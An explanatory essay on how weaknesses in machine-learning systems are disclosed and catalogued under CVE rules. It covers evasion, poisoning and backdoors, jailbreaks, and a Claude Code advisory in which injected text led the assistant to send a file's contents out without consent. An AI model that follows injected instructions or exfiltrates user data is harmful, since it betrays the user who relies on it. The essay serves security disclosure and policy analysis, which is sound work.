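# Disclosure channels that feed public records of machine-learning vulnerabilities

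## How a weakness in a machine-learning system becomes a public record

A vulnerability is a weakness in a computer system that an attacker can use to break its security. Someone who finds one in software usually tells the developer privately, the developer fixes it, and one or both then publish an account of it. Many of these findings also enter Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international list that gives each disclosed vulnerability a number so that software makers, customers and security teams can be sure they mean the same problem. These arrangements predate most current uses of machine learning. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has passed reports between finders and developers since 1988, and the first CVE numbers date from 1999. Both developed around ordinary software, where a vulnerability is nearly always a mistake that a programmer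 can locate and correct.

A machine-learning system contains ordinary software, and people report mistakes in that software as they would in any other. It also contains a model, whose behaviour is learned from data rather than written by programmers. An attacker can make the model fail even when all the code around it works as intended. How, or whether, these failures become public is much less settled.

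### What the system contains and where it can fail

A model is a mathematical function with a large number of adjustable values, its weights. During training, a program repeatedly runs examples (the training data) through the function, measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. The result is a file of weights. Developers rarely write the training program themselves. They use a framework, a software library for building, training or running models, such as TensorFlow or PyTorch. Model-serving software then loads the file and answers requests from other programs. The application built around these parts is the product people use. It gathers the input, passes it to the model and acts on the output, for example by drawing a label on a map or sending an email.

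A weakness can lie in the software, the application or the model itself. A software flaw is an error in ordinary code that someone can locate and patch. In *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems*, Spring, Galyardt and colleagues (2020) give the example of a buffer overflow in TensorFlow, where a program writes past the end of its allotted memory. They see no difficulty in handling such errors under existing arrangements.

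An application-level weakness is a fault in how a product connects a model to data, tools or permissions. For example, an office assistant that can read private files and load web pages may let an attacker steal the files, even though the file reader and the browser each work correctly.

A model-level weakness is a failure that comes from what the model has learned, and it is present even when all the code is correct. Spring and colleagues distinguish a fix, which removes the vulnerable code or retires the system, from a mitigation, which only reduces the impact, for instance by filtering inputs. A developer with a model-level weakness has no faulty code to replace, so the options are mostly mitigations. A slightly different attack may still get through after the developer filters inputs or retrains the model on examples of the original attack. People disagree over whether such a weakness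 is a vulnerability. *The CERT® Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (Householder, Wassermann and colleagues, 2017) gives the broad definition used at CERT/CC, which covers any conditions or behaviours that let someone violate a security policy, written or unwritten.

The main attacks on models are evasion, poisoning, model extraction, and inference about the training data. In evasion, the attacker alters an input so that a trained model gives a wrong output, for example by changing a few pixels in a picture or putting a sticker on the object in front of the camera. In poisoning, the attacker alters the training data or the weights so that the model learns a fault. The fault may be a backdoor, which means the model behaves normally until an input contains a trigger that the attacker chose. In model extraction, the attacker sends a model many queries and trains a copy on the answers.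 An attacker can also use queries to learn about the training data, because a model's outputs may show whether the data included a particular person's record, or may even reproduce part of that record.

Two other attacks mainly concern language models. Prompt injection is text in a model's input that the model wrongly treats as instructions, such as a command in a web page to forward the user's mail. A jailbreak is an input that makes a model produce what its developer trained it to refuse. The person typing is normally the attacker in a jailbreak but often the victim in prompt injection.

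None of these attacks requires an error in the code, but an attacker can use one to carry them out. Someone who breaks into a file server through an ordinary software flaw can replace the model weights stored there. The model is then poisoned, but the report that follows will probably describe a flaw in the file server.

### From finder to catalogue

Householder and colleagues divide the handling of a vulnerability into six phases: discovery, reporting, validation and triage, remediation, public awareness, and deployment of the fix. A finding can be dropped long before the last phase, and different parties have the power to drop it at different points.

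Almost anyone can be the finder. Householder and colleagues mention a five-year-old in San Diego who got into his father's Xbox Live account by holding down the space bar. By 2026 many finders were working with AI. *Disclosed CVEs* (Emberson, 2026) counted about 1,300 CVEs of high or critical severity from notable organisations in June 2026, roughly 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic introduced its Claude Mythos model. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes much of this work as researchers and companies searching code with AI tools, so it is likely to turn up mainly software flaws.

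The finder decides whether to report a weakness, but some finders are not free to do so. People who test a product for its maker have often signed a non-disclosure agreement. Householder and colleagues advise finders to test only on equipment they have authority to use, so outsiders who follow this advice cannot test systems they are unable to buy or download. Academic finders may never think of reporting. Spring and colleagues saw no clear line of communication between the researchers who study flaws in learning algorithms and the people who run systems built on them. A conference paper makes a new attack public, but does not by itself notify any developer.

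A finder who wants to report a weakness can go to a bounty programme, to the developer or to a coordinator. A bug bounty pays outsiders for reports that fall within its published scope. The developer sets that scope, often with help from a company such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd that runs bounties for many clients. A report outside the scope earns nothing and may go no further. Other developers have only a disclosure policy, a set of published rules for reporting, with an email address or web form and no promise of payment. If nobody at the developer answers, or if the weakness affects several developers' products, the finder can turn to a coordinator such as CERT/CC, which passes the report on and helps the parties agree when to publish. Private reporting followed by agreed publication is usually called coordinated disclosure.

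Reports get lost at this stage for mundane reasons. Householder and colleagues often met developers who were unprepared to receive reports from outside. For AI systems, Longpre, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found in *FLARE-AI* that many researchers did not know which channels existed, and that developers often keep two or three separate addresses for different kinds of report. Recipients do not normally pass reports on to other companies, so someone who finds a jailbreak that works on five companies' models has to report it five times. Many people post their jailbreaks on social media instead of reporting them.

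Once a report arrives, an analyst at the developer or the coordinator tries to confirm it and decides how urgent it is. Householder and colleagues list common disputes, including whether the behaviour is reproducible, whether it is relevant to security, and how badly it would affect systems in use. The first two are harder to settle for machine-learning models. A chatbot may answer the same prompt differently on different days, and an analyst who sees one wrong answer has to judge whether it came from an attack or is an ordinary model error. If the developer decides the error is ordinary, it can close the report, and the finder can then either bring in a coordinator or publish alone.

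Checks also fail by letting false records through. Constantin (2026), in *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws*, reported on 55 CVE records that came from a single repository on the code-sharing site GitHub. The security company JFrog found that 54 of them described flaws an AI had made up, yet they had reached the US government's vulnerability database.

The developer decides what to repair and when. After the developer repairs a framework, every company that built it into a product must update its own copy, and some never will. A hosted service is much easier to repair because it runs only on its maker's servers. Householder and colleagues note that the time from a change in the code to the last repaired system can be a matter of minutes. Users don't have to install anything, which is good for them but also gives the maker less reason to publish anything.

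CVE IDs come from CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that may assign them within an agreed scope. The CNA for a product is often its maker, which then gets to decide first whether the product has a vulnerability. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a finder who disagrees can open a dispute. A vulnerability can get a CVE ID before it has a fix. However, each CVE record must name at least one product and cite at least one other public source, so a weakness that the finder and developer keep private never gets a CVE ID. CVE IDs also cover vulnerabilities in a product, not in one organisation's installation of it. Spring and colleagues give wrongly set file permissions as a common example of a real vulnerability that never receives a CVE ID.

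That public source is often the developer's security advisory, which describes the vulnerability, the affected versions and the fix. The developer decides how much detail to give, though a finder with an upcoming conference talk can press for an earlier publication date and may also publish a separate account. CERT/CC also issues notices, which it numbers itself, and according to Spring and colleagues some of these concern vulnerabilities outside the scope of CVE. A report can therefore become public without a CVE ID.

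A weakness without a CVE ID will be missing from the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which takes in every CVE record and nothing else. Spring and colleagues explain that US security rules require civilian federal agencies to patch all known vulnerabilities, and that people usually take "known" to mean "in the NVD". Commercial scanning tools tend to detect which version of a program a machine runs and look up the CVE IDs for that version, so most customers' tools will not show them a weakness that has no ID.

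The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which runs the NVD, used to try to analyse every record and add a severity score and a list of affected products. It dropped this goal in April 2026, after submissions grew by 263% between 2020 and 2025 (NIST, 2026). According to SecurityWeek, NIST still fully analyses vulnerabilities that the US cybersecurity agency CISA lists as known to be under attack, and those in software that federal agencies use or that a presidential order defines as critical. NIST labels the rest "lowest priority" and leaves them in the database with whatever details the CNA supplied. Users who need more can email NIST. A CVE record for a machine-learning framework may therefore be one that nobody at NIST has yet examined.

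Other catalogues sort weaknesses and attacks by type. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE) lists types of weakness, such as "buffer overflow", and a CVE record should name the type its vulnerability belongs to. MITRE, the US non-profit that serves as secretariat of the CVE Program, also keeps ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, with case studies of their use. An ATLAS entry on evasion describes a method and does not need to have a CVE ID or name a vulnerable version of any product. MITRE decides what ATLAS includes, and Longpre and colleagues counted 53 fields in the form for submitting a case.

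### Four weaknesses in one system

Suppose a contractor builds a system that labels vehicles in aerial images for a government customer. The contractor took some of the training images itself and downloaded the rest from a public website. It trained the model with an open-source framework and runs it on open-source model-serving software. Anyone can download the framework and the serving software, but nobody outside the contractor and its customer can obtain the finished system. The customer's analysts see a map with a mark for each car, bus and truck.

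The framework's loader, the function that opens model files, runs any code in the file, so a doctored file gives an attacker control of the machine that opens it.

The serving interface is open to anyone on the network. The software does not require a password by default. Its developers recommend in the manual that users restrict access, but the contractor never did.

A certain pattern painted on a truck's roof makes the model label the truck as a bus. The loader and the serving software don't cause the error, and the model is the one the contractor meant to build.

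Some of the training images are poisoned. Before the contractor downloaded them, someone added altered pictures to the public website, and the model learned from those pictures to ignore any vehicle with a small yellow square on its roof. On all other images, the model performs as well as the contractor promised.

An attacker could use any of these four weaknesses to hide a truck from the analysts. A tester hired by the contractor who found all four in the same week would have to write four reports and persuade a different group of people with each. Which of the four would end in a public record?

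## What the CVE rules admit, and whether a model can have a vulnerability

CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) decide whether any of the contractor's four weaknesses can receive a CVE ID, under CVE Program rules they have agreed to follow. The current version of the rules, 4.2.0, took effect on 25 August 2026. Only one rule mentions AI and machine learning, and it bars CNAs from deciding a case on the type of technology alone. Otherwise, CNAs must apply general rules about products to machine-learning reports.

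### What counts as a vulnerability

The programme's definition of a vulnerability has two parts. The first covers a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to damage confidentiality, integrity or availability, which roughly means whether secrets stay secret, whether data and results are right, and whether the system keeps running. The second is CERT/CC's broad definition, which requires only that someone can violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. Neither part mentions code or requires that the weakness be repairable. An attacker who paints a roof so that a model calls a truck a bus has corrupted a result, which fits the first part about as well as tampering with a database would.

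CNAs then apply a series of narrower rules, each marked as a must, a should or a may. Nearly all the rules that decide whether a model has a vulnerability are shoulds and mays, so two CNAs can both follow the rules and reach opposite answers on the same report. A CNA that is still unsure after an honest effort should assign the ID anyway (rule 4.4.3), so that people debating the problem have a common name for it.

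Under rule 4.1.2, a CNA should not count behaviour as a vulnerability if it has no effect on security, such as wider access for an attacker, reduced availability, or some other breach of policy. This rule separates attacks from ordinary mistakes. A model that mislabels one truck in fifty on normal images is inaccurate, but no attacker gains anything from that. Letting an attacker choose which truck is mislabelled does affect security, provided the product had a policy, even an unspoken one, that outsiders must not choose the labels. Most people would assume such a policy for a surveillance system, but a CNA could reasonably say that an app for sorting holiday photographs had none.

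The only rule that mentions AI forbids CNAs to assign or refuse an ID solely because of the type of technology (4.2.3). At a workshop for CNAs in October 2024, the speakers who presented this change summed it up as "Open season on cloud! And AI! Anything!", according to notes published by the CVE Program (2024). They also said that CNAs keep their discretion over what to assign IDs for. A CNA therefore needs another reason to turn down a report about a model, and the other rules provide several.

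### The loader and the open interface

The framework's loader is the easy case because the framework is a public product and the loader runs any code in a model file, which lets an attacker take control of a machine. Many products include the same loader, so a CNA must give them all one shared ID (4.2.13). The record would probably name the framework and not the contractor's system, so the customer would learn of the flaw only if it knew which framework the contractor used.

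The serving interface with no password is harder to classify, and the rule on it has recently changed. In the 2024 version, the CVE Program told CNAs that insecure default settings should count as vulnerabilities. The 2026 version has six sub-rules. A CNA should find a vulnerability if the default lets an attacker exploit the product directly, as a missing password does. But it may decide otherwise if the developers document the default consistently and users widely know about it. The warning in the manual therefore gives the developers of the serving software a reasonable argument that the missing password is not a vulnerability. If they later change the default to make it secure, however, CNAs should agree that a vulnerability existed.

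### Evasion

The painted truck runs into the rule on getting past detection, number 4.1.7 in the 2024 version and 4.1.6 now. In the current wording, a CNA should not treat the ability to bypass "inherently imperfect" detection as a vulnerability, unless the technique is fundamentally ineffective or its implementation contains a specific vulnerability. The rule makes good sense for antivirus programs. Everyone knows they miss some malware, and without the rule each new piece they missed could become a CVE record. A spam or malware classifier built on machine learning fits the same description, so a CNA would normally turn down a report of evading one. (CVE-2019-20634, an ID for a machine-learning email filter, dates from before the 2024 rules.)

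It is less clear that a program for labelling vehicles performs "detection" in this sense. Detection appears in the rule alongside techniques for blocking exploits, which suggests that the drafters had security tools in mind. A CNA that reads the rule narrowly would judge the painted truck under the general definition, where it has a fair chance of qualifying, while one that reads it broadly would ask the finder to show that an exception applies.

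The exceptions have become less helpful to finders. The 2024 version's example was a product that explicitly claims to detect a specific pattern and fails to. A contractor that had promised in writing to mark every truck would arguably have made such a claim. The 2026 version drops this example. A finder must now argue that the technique is fundamentally ineffective, which is hard when the model labels nearly all ordinary images correctly. The finder could reply that it is ineffective against anyone trying to fool it. The CVE Program lists the new wording as a clarification, but it seems to narrow the exceptions for evasion.

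A reluctant CNA could also cite rule 4.1.4, under which physical attacks should not count unless the product has a feature, claim or policy meant to resist them. That objection seems weak, because the rule's examples concern theft, damage and access to a computer's hardware, and painting a truck doesn't involve touching the contractor's equipment.

Suppose a CNA accepts the report, and the next day the tester finds a second pattern, which makes the model label trucks as cars. The CNA should decide whether this is a separate vulnerability by considering whether the two can be fixed independently (4.1.9). With ordinary code, a programmer can usually tell, because patching one function doesn't fix a mistake in another. With a model, the contractor would have to retrain on pictures of the first pattern and then test whether the second still worked. A CNA that is uncertain should assign a single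 ID (4.2.12). The model might then have a single ID for evasion in general, which no amount of retraining would clearly resolve. If the patterns proved separately fixable, the number of IDs would have no obvious limit. When a fix is incomplete, a CNA may either treat the remaining insecurity as a new vulnerability or keep using the old ID (4.2.8).

### Poisoning

The rules are more promising for poisoning. Under 4.1.8, a CNA may find a vulnerability in a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, such as through a backdoor or supply-chain compromise, but it doesn't have to. A CNA must not treat general-purpose malicious code as a vulnerability (4.1.7), which keeps ordinary viruses out of the CVE list.

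The best fit for 4.1.8 is a model whose developer published clean weights that an attacker later altered on a download site. Users can compare their copy with the original. The contractor's model fits less well because somebody altered the training images before the contractor used them, so there was never a version without the backdoor. The wording of 4.1.8 would allow a CNA to say either that nobody modified the product, or that the contractor's intended product was a model without a backdoor and the attacker changed it through the data.

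The finder could instead ask for an ID for the image collection, since that is what the attacker altered and other developers may have downloaded it. The CNA would then have to decide whether a set of pictures on a website is a product, and which release of it was affected. A backdoored model that an attacker trains from scratch and uploads under an attractive name is another difficult case, because it does what its maker intended and so is more like malware than a product with a weakness.

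### Private products and shared models

These arguments probably don't matter for the contractor's own model. CNAs should not assign IDs to vulnerabilities in products that are not and never were publicly available (4.2.10). Only the contractor and its customer have ever had the labelling system, so neither the painted truck nor the yellow square qualifies for an ID, however serious it is. Weaknesses that stay private also get no IDs (4.2.5), and a defence customer has obvious reasons not to disclose a way to hide trucks.

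The exclusion may once have been narrower. According to Spring and colleagues, the rules in force in 2020 required CNAs to refuse products that were neither publicly available nor licensable, so a labelling system that a contractor licensed to a government could perhaps have qualified. The present rule is only a "should", but it no longer mentions licensing. Hosted services qualify even if users never receive a copy of the model, since CNAs must put a special tag on records for products that exist only as hosted services.

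A weakness in a bespoke model can still reach the public record indirectly. If the contractor had started from a public model that already contained the backdoor, a CNA could assign an ID to the public model. The contractor's version would have inherited the backdoor, as it did the loader's flaw, but would not appear in the record.

The rules on shared faults are harder to apply to models than to software. Products that share vulnerable code must share an ID, and products that don't should each get their own (4.2.13), so a CNA would first have to decide whether a file of weights is code. If a jailbreak works on five companies' separately trained chatbots, which share no code, the CNAs involved should assign five IDs under this rule. However, rule 4.2.14 requires a single ID when products are vulnerable because they use a common function or specification that nobody can use securely. If a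 CNA regards the usual way of training chatbots as such a function, the jailbreak would get one ID.

### When the maker says no

If a maker decides that its product has a vulnerability, other CNAs should agree (4.1.1). There is no matching rule for denials, but a maker that is also the CNA for its product gets the first opportunity to assign an ID. If the weakness is already public and the maker declines or lets 72 hours pass, a Root (an organisation that oversees a group of CNAs) must judge for itself whether a vulnerability exists. If the Root thinks one does, it must have another CNA assign the ID within a further 72 hours. If the weakness is still private and the maker denies that it is a vulnerability, the finder has to go through the programme's dispute procedure.

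A finder whose report is rejected thus has a reason to publish it, because publication forces a second opinion by a deadline. This is in tension with coordinated disclosure, in which finders are expected to wait. At the 2024 workshop, one commenter said that the programme has no mechanism to block an assignment, so a CNA that declines to write a record can expect someone else to write it and can then dispute the result. That is probably too optimistic for model-level weaknesses, because the Root applies the same "should" and "may" rules as the maker and can refuse for the same reasons.

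### The working group and its playbook

The CVE Program has been trying since 2024 to give CNAs firmer guidance on AI. That March, after a conference in Raleigh, North Carolina, Board members and other participants applied the draft of the new rules to examples of supposed AI vulnerabilities. They concluded that nothing prevented CNAs from assigning IDs to vulnerabilities in large language models, according to the CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024). CNAs still have the hard task of determining which behaviours of a language model are vulnerabilities.

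An informal group kept meeting on the question. By August it met regularly enough that a Board member asked whether the Board was supposed to vote on new working groups, and the Board asked for a charter. The CVE Program's *CVE Board Meeting Notes* (2024) from that month list four topics. The group thought vulnerabilities in AI tools were straightforward. It had not settled whether poor output could be a vulnerability, or whether a vulnerability existed when a company used a model trained on medical conditions for business decisions. It also did not know how to record affected versions of a service that changes every day. By then, CNAs of last resort, which handle products that no other CNA covers, were repeatedly getting the same questions.

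At the October workshop two months later, the group's representatives said that CNAs do not assign IDs for poor responses from a language model, but that a model that violates an explicit or implicit security policy could warrant one. They had discussed models that write insecure code and noted that the same model can also write secure code, so showing a fault might require statistical methods. They also saw that the CVE Program's test is hard to apply in practice because developers of language models are generally not specific about what their models will refuse to generate. A finder who reports a jailbreak as a policy violation may have no written policy to cite, and a developer that publishes a detailed policy makes it easier for outsiders to show a vulnerability.

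In December a Board member pressed for guidance on AI and warned that outside organisations might otherwise define the scope of CVE for it (CVE Program, 2024). A first draft of a playbook, which proposed adding AI tags to records, was ready for review in May 2025 (CVE Program, 2025). On 1 October 2025 the group presented a draft to the Board that concentrated on prompt injection and bugs in the loading of model files. The group stressed that most problems arise in applications of models, not in the models themselves (CVE Program, *CVE Board Meeting Minutes*, 2025). The Board had not yet decided whether to publish the draft as a white paper or a blog post.

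The programme does not appear to have published the playbook since. The August 2026 rules name six documents that CNAs may need to consult, but the playbook is not one of them, and none of the changes listed for that version is specific to AI. The virtual forum on AI that the CVE Program (2026) held in July 2026 was about the large number of vulnerabilities that AI tools were finding in other software. A CNA that receives a report of evasion or poisoning therefore still has little guidance beyond the general rules and its own judgement.

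### NVIDIA's case against IDs for models

NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*, a post on its developer site, takes the working group's remark about applications much further. NVIDIA wants CNAs to ask two questions before giving a model an ID. The first is whether the model has failed at its intended job of turning inputs into outputs, in a way that violates a security property. The second is whether the problem is particular to this model, so that an ID would help users find and fix it, rather than a restatement of an attack that works on all models. NVIDIA thinks the answer to both is almost always no.

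Its main comparison is with SQL injection, an attack in which someone types database commands into a website's form and the site passes them to the database. The database runs the commands as designed. The fault is in the website, which should never have let a stranger's text reach the database as commands. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to each class of attack.

| Attack | Where NVIDIA places the fault | What NVIDIA would do |
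|---|---|---|
| Model extraction | A service that allows unlimited queries or returns too much detail | Control access and limit outputs |
| Inference about training data | A system that exposes the model without enough protection | Use differential privacy or monitor queries |
| Evasion and jailbreaks | An application that fails to detect or limit hostile inputs | Handle the risk in the application's design |
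| Malicious code in a model file | The framework or the file format | Use a safe format; give any CVE ID to the framework |
| Poisoning | Usually the supply chain; in deliberate cases, perhaps the weights | Check where data comes from; possibly assign a CVE ID |

The argument is persuasive for malicious model files, where the mistake is in an ordinary program. It also works well for extraction, because a service can limit how many questions it answers and how much detail it gives.

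Whether evasion counts as a vulnerability depends heavily on what the model is "intended" to do. NVIDIA is right that a fooled model is still applying its parameters as trained, but a program with a buffer overflow is also executing its instructions as written. People call the overflow a flaw because the programmer wanted something else, and the developers of a road-sign classifier certainly want it to recognise stop signs. The comparison with SQL injection is also incomplete. A web developer can prevent SQL injection by keeping commands and data separate, but an application developer has no comparable technique against adversarial images, or at least had none in 2020, when Spring and colleagues reviewed the field and found that most advice on defending models had quickly proved inadequate. Differential privacy, one of NVIDIA's two remedies for leaks of training data, normally means adding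 noise during training, which a team building an application around a finished model cannot do.

NVIDIA makes one exception, for backdoors that an attacker plants by deliberately poisoning training data. Anyone with the trigger can reproduce such a backdoor, and it exists only in particular weight files. NVIDIA allows that a backdoored model may deserve a CVE ID, although it would often prefer to rely on checks of where data and weights come from. The exception is sensible, but it weakens the claim about intended function, because a backdoored model also applies its parameters as trained. It differs from other models on NVIDIA's second question, since only this file has the fault and a user who learns of it can delete the file. The serious part of NVIDIA's case is therefore about whether an ID would be useful. Its reading of the definition matters less and is incomplete, since it cites only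 confidentiality, integrity and availability and leaves out the broader half about security policies.

### A thought experiment at CERT/CC

Spring and colleagues, two of whom worked at CERT/CC, asked what would happen if CNAs did assign such IDs. They took the most general case they could find, a notice CERT/CC had published as VU#425163. CERT/CC warned there that attackers can force arbitrary wrong answers from classifiers trained by gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a model's weights step by step. The notice had no CVE ID, and Spring and colleagues asked whether the CNA rules of 2020 would justify one.

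Spring and colleagues found that the CVE rules would allow an ID for a classifier's weakness to misleading inputs. The rules required a behaviour to violate a security policy, and a classifier's acceptable error rate can serve as the policy. An attacker who can produce rare, misleading inputs at will pushes the errors above that rate. The rules also covered how many IDs to assign. For comparison, they looked at computer arithmetic with decimal fractions, which has well-known traps. Careful programmers can avoid these, so each product that falls into them gets its own ID. Nobody knew a secure way to train a model with gradient descent, so the algorithm would get a single ID shared by every product that used it. MD5, an old algorithm for computing short fingerprints of files, had already received such an ID, CVE-2004-2761, after researchers learned to make two different files with the same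 fingerprint.

The current rules keep most of this reasoning. Rule 4.2.14 still contains the test for a single ID, and rule 4.1.13 cites the MD5 record as an example of how changes over time can create new vulnerabilities. The main new obstacle is the rule on imperfect detection.

Spring and colleagues then followed the imaginary ID through the daily work of vulnerability handling and found problems at nearly every step. Analysts often rank reports with the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates the severity of the reasonable worst case from 0 to 10. Gradient descent has so many uses that almost any worst case is reasonable. An attacker may be able to work over a network, without a password or help from the user, and a wrong answer may cause a car crash. The resulting score is 10.0, the maximum. Spring and colleagues doubted that this was sensible and suspected that the scoring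 system was to blame.

It is also hard to find out who is affected. No list exists of which products use which algorithms, and companies might refuse to supply one, claiming that their choice of algorithm is a trade secret. Scanning tools could not detect the problem by looking up a version number. Spring and colleagues thought it quite possible that the CVE IDs would exist but never be matched to any real system. Even a security team that identified its affected systems might have no patch to install.

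Researchers who study attacks on models usually publish without warning anyone, and by 2020 they had produced more than 1,900 papers in about six years. Security teams, however, expect notice before publication. Assigning an ID would immediately make many of these researchers vulnerability finders, and Spring and colleagues were almost certain that the two customs would conflict. They also expected the researchers to be puzzled by an ID for something that had been common knowledge for years.

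They hoped mainly that IDs would improve communication by giving researchers, engineers and security teams a common reference, even if each group used it differently. Researchers might also learn how security teams work through using IDs, whereas earlier efforts had focused on teaching security teams about machine learning. System owners could use IDs to keep track of the workarounds each system needs. Some would discover that they had adopted more vulnerable systems than they realised, and would reconsider whether they needed them. If researchers found a real fix, there would already be a way to deliver it.

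Several of the authors and their colleagues at CERT/CC still thought that VU#425163 would be better as a category than as a CVE record, partly because nobody owns gradient descent, so nobody is responsible for fixing it. The CWE catalogue of weakness types already had such a category, CWE-1039, which covers recognition systems that handle adversarial inputs inadequately.

A trained model avoids some of these problems, because a published model has a maker and exists as a file that a security team can search for. Spring and colleagues considered a trained model fairly clearly a product to which a CNA could assign an ID, though with difficulties of its own. Their view of categories also gives an answer to NVIDIA's second question. Two web browsers that each contain a buffer overflow receive two IDs, even though the type of mistake is the same, and Spring and colleagues would treat two flawed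 learning algorithms in the same way. If that is right, the fact that other models suffer from the same kind of attack is no reason to refuse a model an ID, since the ID identifies the case in one product and the catalogue of types describes the attack.

### Whether an ID helps when there is no patch

CNAs should assign IDs whether or not a fix is available (4.2.7). Vulnerabilities in products that their makers no longer repair should also get IDs, with a tag marking the product as unsupported. NVIDIA describes CVE IDs as a means of tracking discrete, fixable weaknesses, which is the usual case but not a requirement of the rules.

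The rules contain a test of usefulness that is less strict than NVIDIA's. CNAs should disclose a vulnerability and assign an ID if it could cause significant harm, or if people other than the maker need to act or assess their own risk (4.2.2.2). People can assess their risk even when there is no patch. MD5 users, for example, could not repair the algorithm but could stop relying on it. Some CNAs also publish records that require no action from customers. Microsoft began doing this in June 2024 for critical cloud service flaws that it fixes on its own side, and Google later adopted a similar policy.

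Backdoored weights on a public site easily pass this test. Users can search for the file, remove it and download another, which is about as much as they can do about many software flaws. NVIDIA's position on this case is close to that of Spring and colleagues. They also nearly agree on the opposite extreme, because NVIDIA rejects IDs that merely restate a class of attack and several people at CERT/CC wanted a category for gradient descent.

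A CVE ID for gradient descent could do harm in the United States, where civilian federal agencies in practice have to patch whatever the National Vulnerability Database lists. An agency could not patch an affected classifier, so it would have to retire the system, obtain an exception or ignore the rule. An agency that gets used to ignoring one record may ignore others, and a maximum severity score would make the problem worse.

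The main disagreement is about evasion of a particular model that many people have downloaded. Suppose the contractor had published its vehicle model, car parks now used it to raise their barriers, and someone showed that a printed pattern reliably made it classify a truck as a car. NVIDIA would say that every image model has such patterns and that the car parks should have planned for them. But a car park operator who reads about this pattern can put a height sensor or an attendant at the entrance, which an operator who has read only that image models are imperfect probably won't do. In this case, the argument for an ID seems stronger.

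The harder problem is identifying a fixed version of the model. A CVE record should name the fixed version where there is one, and for a software flaw the maker can usually point to the changed lines. A model's maker could retrain it and show that the printed pattern no longer works, but a tester might then find another pattern in an afternoon. The record would then list a fixed version that left operators no safer than before.

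## What developers put in security advisories and what they leave out

The maker of the car-park model would probably write that record itself, along with the security advisory that the record cites. Developers write advisories mainly for customers who have an update to install. An advisory lists the affected versions and the fix, and it usually also rates the severity and explains what an attacker could do and under what conditions. It may offer a workaround for people who can't update yet. Open-source developers often publish their advisories on GitHub, which gives each one an identifier beginning with GHSA, whether or not it also has a CVE ID.

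A 2025 advisory for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, is typical of those for AI products. Claude Code runs on the programmer's own computer and can run a list of commands without asking for confirmation. According to GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Anthropic-Ai/Claude-Code package*, the list was too broad, so an attacker could make the assistant read a file and send its contents over the network without the user's consent. The attacker first had to get untrusted text into the context window, the text the model works from. Users with automatic updates had already received the fix.

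Anthropic attributed the flaw to the list, which makes it an application-level weakness. The attack also requires the model to follow instructions in a stranger's text, but Anthropic describes this in the advisory as a condition of the attack rather than as the flaw. The update improves the list, but the model may still follow injected instructions.

### The developer as its own CNA

The CVE Program's 2024 rules require a developer that is also a CNA to have at least one public place for its advisories, but only recommend publishing an advisory for each vulnerability. Because the developer has the right to decide first on CVE IDs, it can also announce in advance which reports it will turn down.

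Developers have legitimate reasons to become CNAs. In a November 2025 message to a mailing list hosted by Openwall (2025), the writer urged open-source maintainers to do so because people were using AI assistants to produce dubious CVE reports, with curl and dnsmasq among the affected projects. The writer mainly argued that a CNA controls the assignment process. The same control that helps a maintainer keep out false records would let a company just as easily keep out true ones it finds inconvenient.

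The CVE Program has been recruiting CNAs and had 502 by the end of March 2026. In April an official at CISA, the US agency that funds the programme, said AI companies should be better represented in it (*AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, Infosecurity Magazine, 2026). She was thinking mostly of AI companies that find flaws in other people's software.

Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a participating AI company that finds a flaw in another maker's product must not assign an ID if the maker is itself a CNA. If the maker is not a CNA, the AI company can assign an ID and publish the record after 72 hours, provided no other CNA has done so. A laboratory that finds a flaw in a competitor's chatbot application would therefore still have to persuade the competitor to assign an ID if the competitor is a CNA.

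Even willing developers can take a long time to publish. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers, which stood at 5,087 on 2 November 2026. The maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 and patched 629, and there were 733 CVE IDs and GitHub advisories in total. Some reports may be false positives, and others are probably still within the agreed waiting period. Anthropic also publishes a hash of each finding, a short fingerprint of the text, so that anyone can later check that the details it releases match what it held at the time.

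### OpenAI's CVE policy

OpenAI is a CNA for its own products and services. In its November 2025 CVE assignment policy, OpenAI (2025) commits to acknowledging reports within three business days, sharing the CVE ID with the finder once it reserves one, and listing confirmed CVEs on a public page. Finders must keep quiet while OpenAI works on a fix, and the policy sets no limit on how long the fix may take.

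OpenAI will generally assign IDs for vulnerabilities in software it distributes, such as programs users install on their own computers. The vulnerability must be exploitable and important. OpenAI will not assign IDs for misconfigurations, merely informative findings, or fixes that only add another layer of defence.

OpenAI will generally not reserve a CVE ID for a server-side issue, meaning one on its own machines. Most people use ChatGPT through a website, so this excludes much of what OpenAI runs. Under its policy, OpenAI could repair a website flaw that let one user read another's conversations, thank the finder and pay a bounty without publishing a CVE record.

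The policy also covers only vulnerabilities discovered outside OpenAI's standard internal security processes. If OpenAI's own testers find a serious flaw in an application that millions of people have installed, the policy doesn't commit the company to giving it an ID. This exclusion probably matters more now than it did in 2025, because companies increasingly use AI to find flaws in their own code, which leaves fewer for outsiders to report.

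OpenAI puts model behaviour out of scope, such as jailbreaks, hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and policy bypasses, and asks people to report it through separate AI safety channels. It does not mention evasion or poisoning by name. OpenAI has released some models with downloadable weights, and a backdoor in those weights would be hard to classify. A finder could argue that the weights are software that OpenAI distributes, while OpenAI could reply that a backdoor is model behaviour.

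Parts of OpenAI's policy are difficult to reconcile with the CVE rule against deciding whether to assign an ID by type of technology alone, which names cloud services as well as AI. OpenAI has some room for exceptions because it qualifies its statement about server-side issues with "generally". It could also argue that most jailbreaks have no effect on security, which would be a permissible reason to refuse them CVE IDs. But a jailbreak that makes a model reveal another customer's data does affect security, and OpenAI would need a better reason to refuse it an ID than the fault being in the model.

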